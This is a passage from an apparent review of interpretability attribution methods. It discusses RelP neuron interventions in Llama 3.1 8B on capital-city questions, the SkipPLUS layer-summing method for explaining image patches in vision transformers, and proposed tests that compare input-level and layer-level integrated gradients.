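Even RelP's best-performing variant does no better on average than ordinary attribution patching. The benchmark scores edges between whole blocks and heads, whereas the verb-agreement test scores single neurons. The evidence for RelP's clear advantage over integration therefore comes mainly from single neurons and one grammatical task.

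### Changing selected neurons directly

A large ablation test shows that a circuit works as a whole, but not what each part does. Arora and colleagues also applied RelP to 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin.

For the Dallas question, they kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely tokens. They picked 23 of these that had meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

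One neuron in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Multiplying its activation by factors from 0 to 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This result agrees with the attribution and is better evidence of the neuron's role than its score alone. The tests of whole groups are less conclusive, because the researchers chose the neurons by hand and selected one factor for each group. A factor of −4 also creates activations that the model may never produce on its own.

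### Explaining image patches from later layers

Layer attributions can also serve to explain the input. The test is then to remove input tokens or patches instead of hidden units. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, studied this in vision transformers. Their method treats each layer in turn as the start of the network, applies an existing attribution method from there, and adds up the results for each patch position:

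Score of a patch = Σ score of its position when the network starts at layer ℓ

The version called PLUS adds up the scores from all the layers. SkipPLUS leaves out the first half of the layers, so in a 12-layer network it adds up the scores from the last six.

The researchers tested three image classifiers on 5,000 photographs and 2,000 bone X-rays. They removed or inserted the highest-scoring patches step by step and measured the effect on accuracy and on the probability of the correct class. They left removed patches out of the input instead of painting them over, to avoid grey squares that did not appear in the training images. The remaining patches kept their original positions.

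SkipPLUS gave its best results with DecompX, which follows each token's contribution forward through the layers. The combination did better than all other methods, including DecompX alone, in nearly every test. In the insertion test on one model, it was only competitive with the best method. SkipPLUS also improved gradient × input enough to place it among the best methods. Random scores did surprisingly well for insertion, because the classifiers can recognize an object from almost any set of patches. The deletion test separates good scores from bad ones more clearly.

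The scores of late positions identified the important patches better than scores traced back to the first layer. This is surprising, since a position in a late layer contains information from many patches. Mehri and colleagues attribute the improvement to noise from the early layers. When they left out the initial layers one at a time, two starting points stood out, the first layer and the middle one. They chose the middle after seeing these results, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

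The first half of the network may still be important for the decision, because the finding is only about which layers give useful scores for patches.

Mehri and colleagues also found that methods that multiply one table per layer, as CA-LIG does, can drive all the final scores towards zero, because they multiply many small numbers. Adding up separate layers avoids this. Since PLUS works with any attribution method, one could use it to add up layer integrated gradients over the later layers. This would be a simple alternative to CA-LIG that doesn't use attention gradients or multiply across layers.

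### Comparing input scores and layer scores directly

These experiments leave open whether layer scores are more faithful than input scores. The circuit tests compare methods for hidden units only with one another. CA-LIG outperforms input-level integrated gradients, but this may be because it uses attention gradients, not because it uses layers. SkipPLUS comes closer to a fair comparison because it changes only the layers and not the attribution method, but its published comparisons mostly use methods other than integrated gradients.

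A direct comparison of layers would use integrated gradients throughout, with the same target score, baseline prompts and number of steps. It would score each token position at the embeddings and at each later layer, then remove the same number of input tokens according to each layer's ranking. This would show whether hidden-layer scores explain the input better than embedding scores do. A second test would patch each position at the layer where it was scored, to check whether the scores predict the effects of interventions better at some layers than at others.

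The usual circuit tasks are unsuitable for the first test. "The secretaries near the cars" and its counterfactual differ only in the word "secretaries". All other token embeddings are the same, so input-level integrated gradients must attribute the entire change to that word. Its ranking is correct, but only because no other word differs. A useful test needs prompts that differ in many words, only some of which affect the decision.
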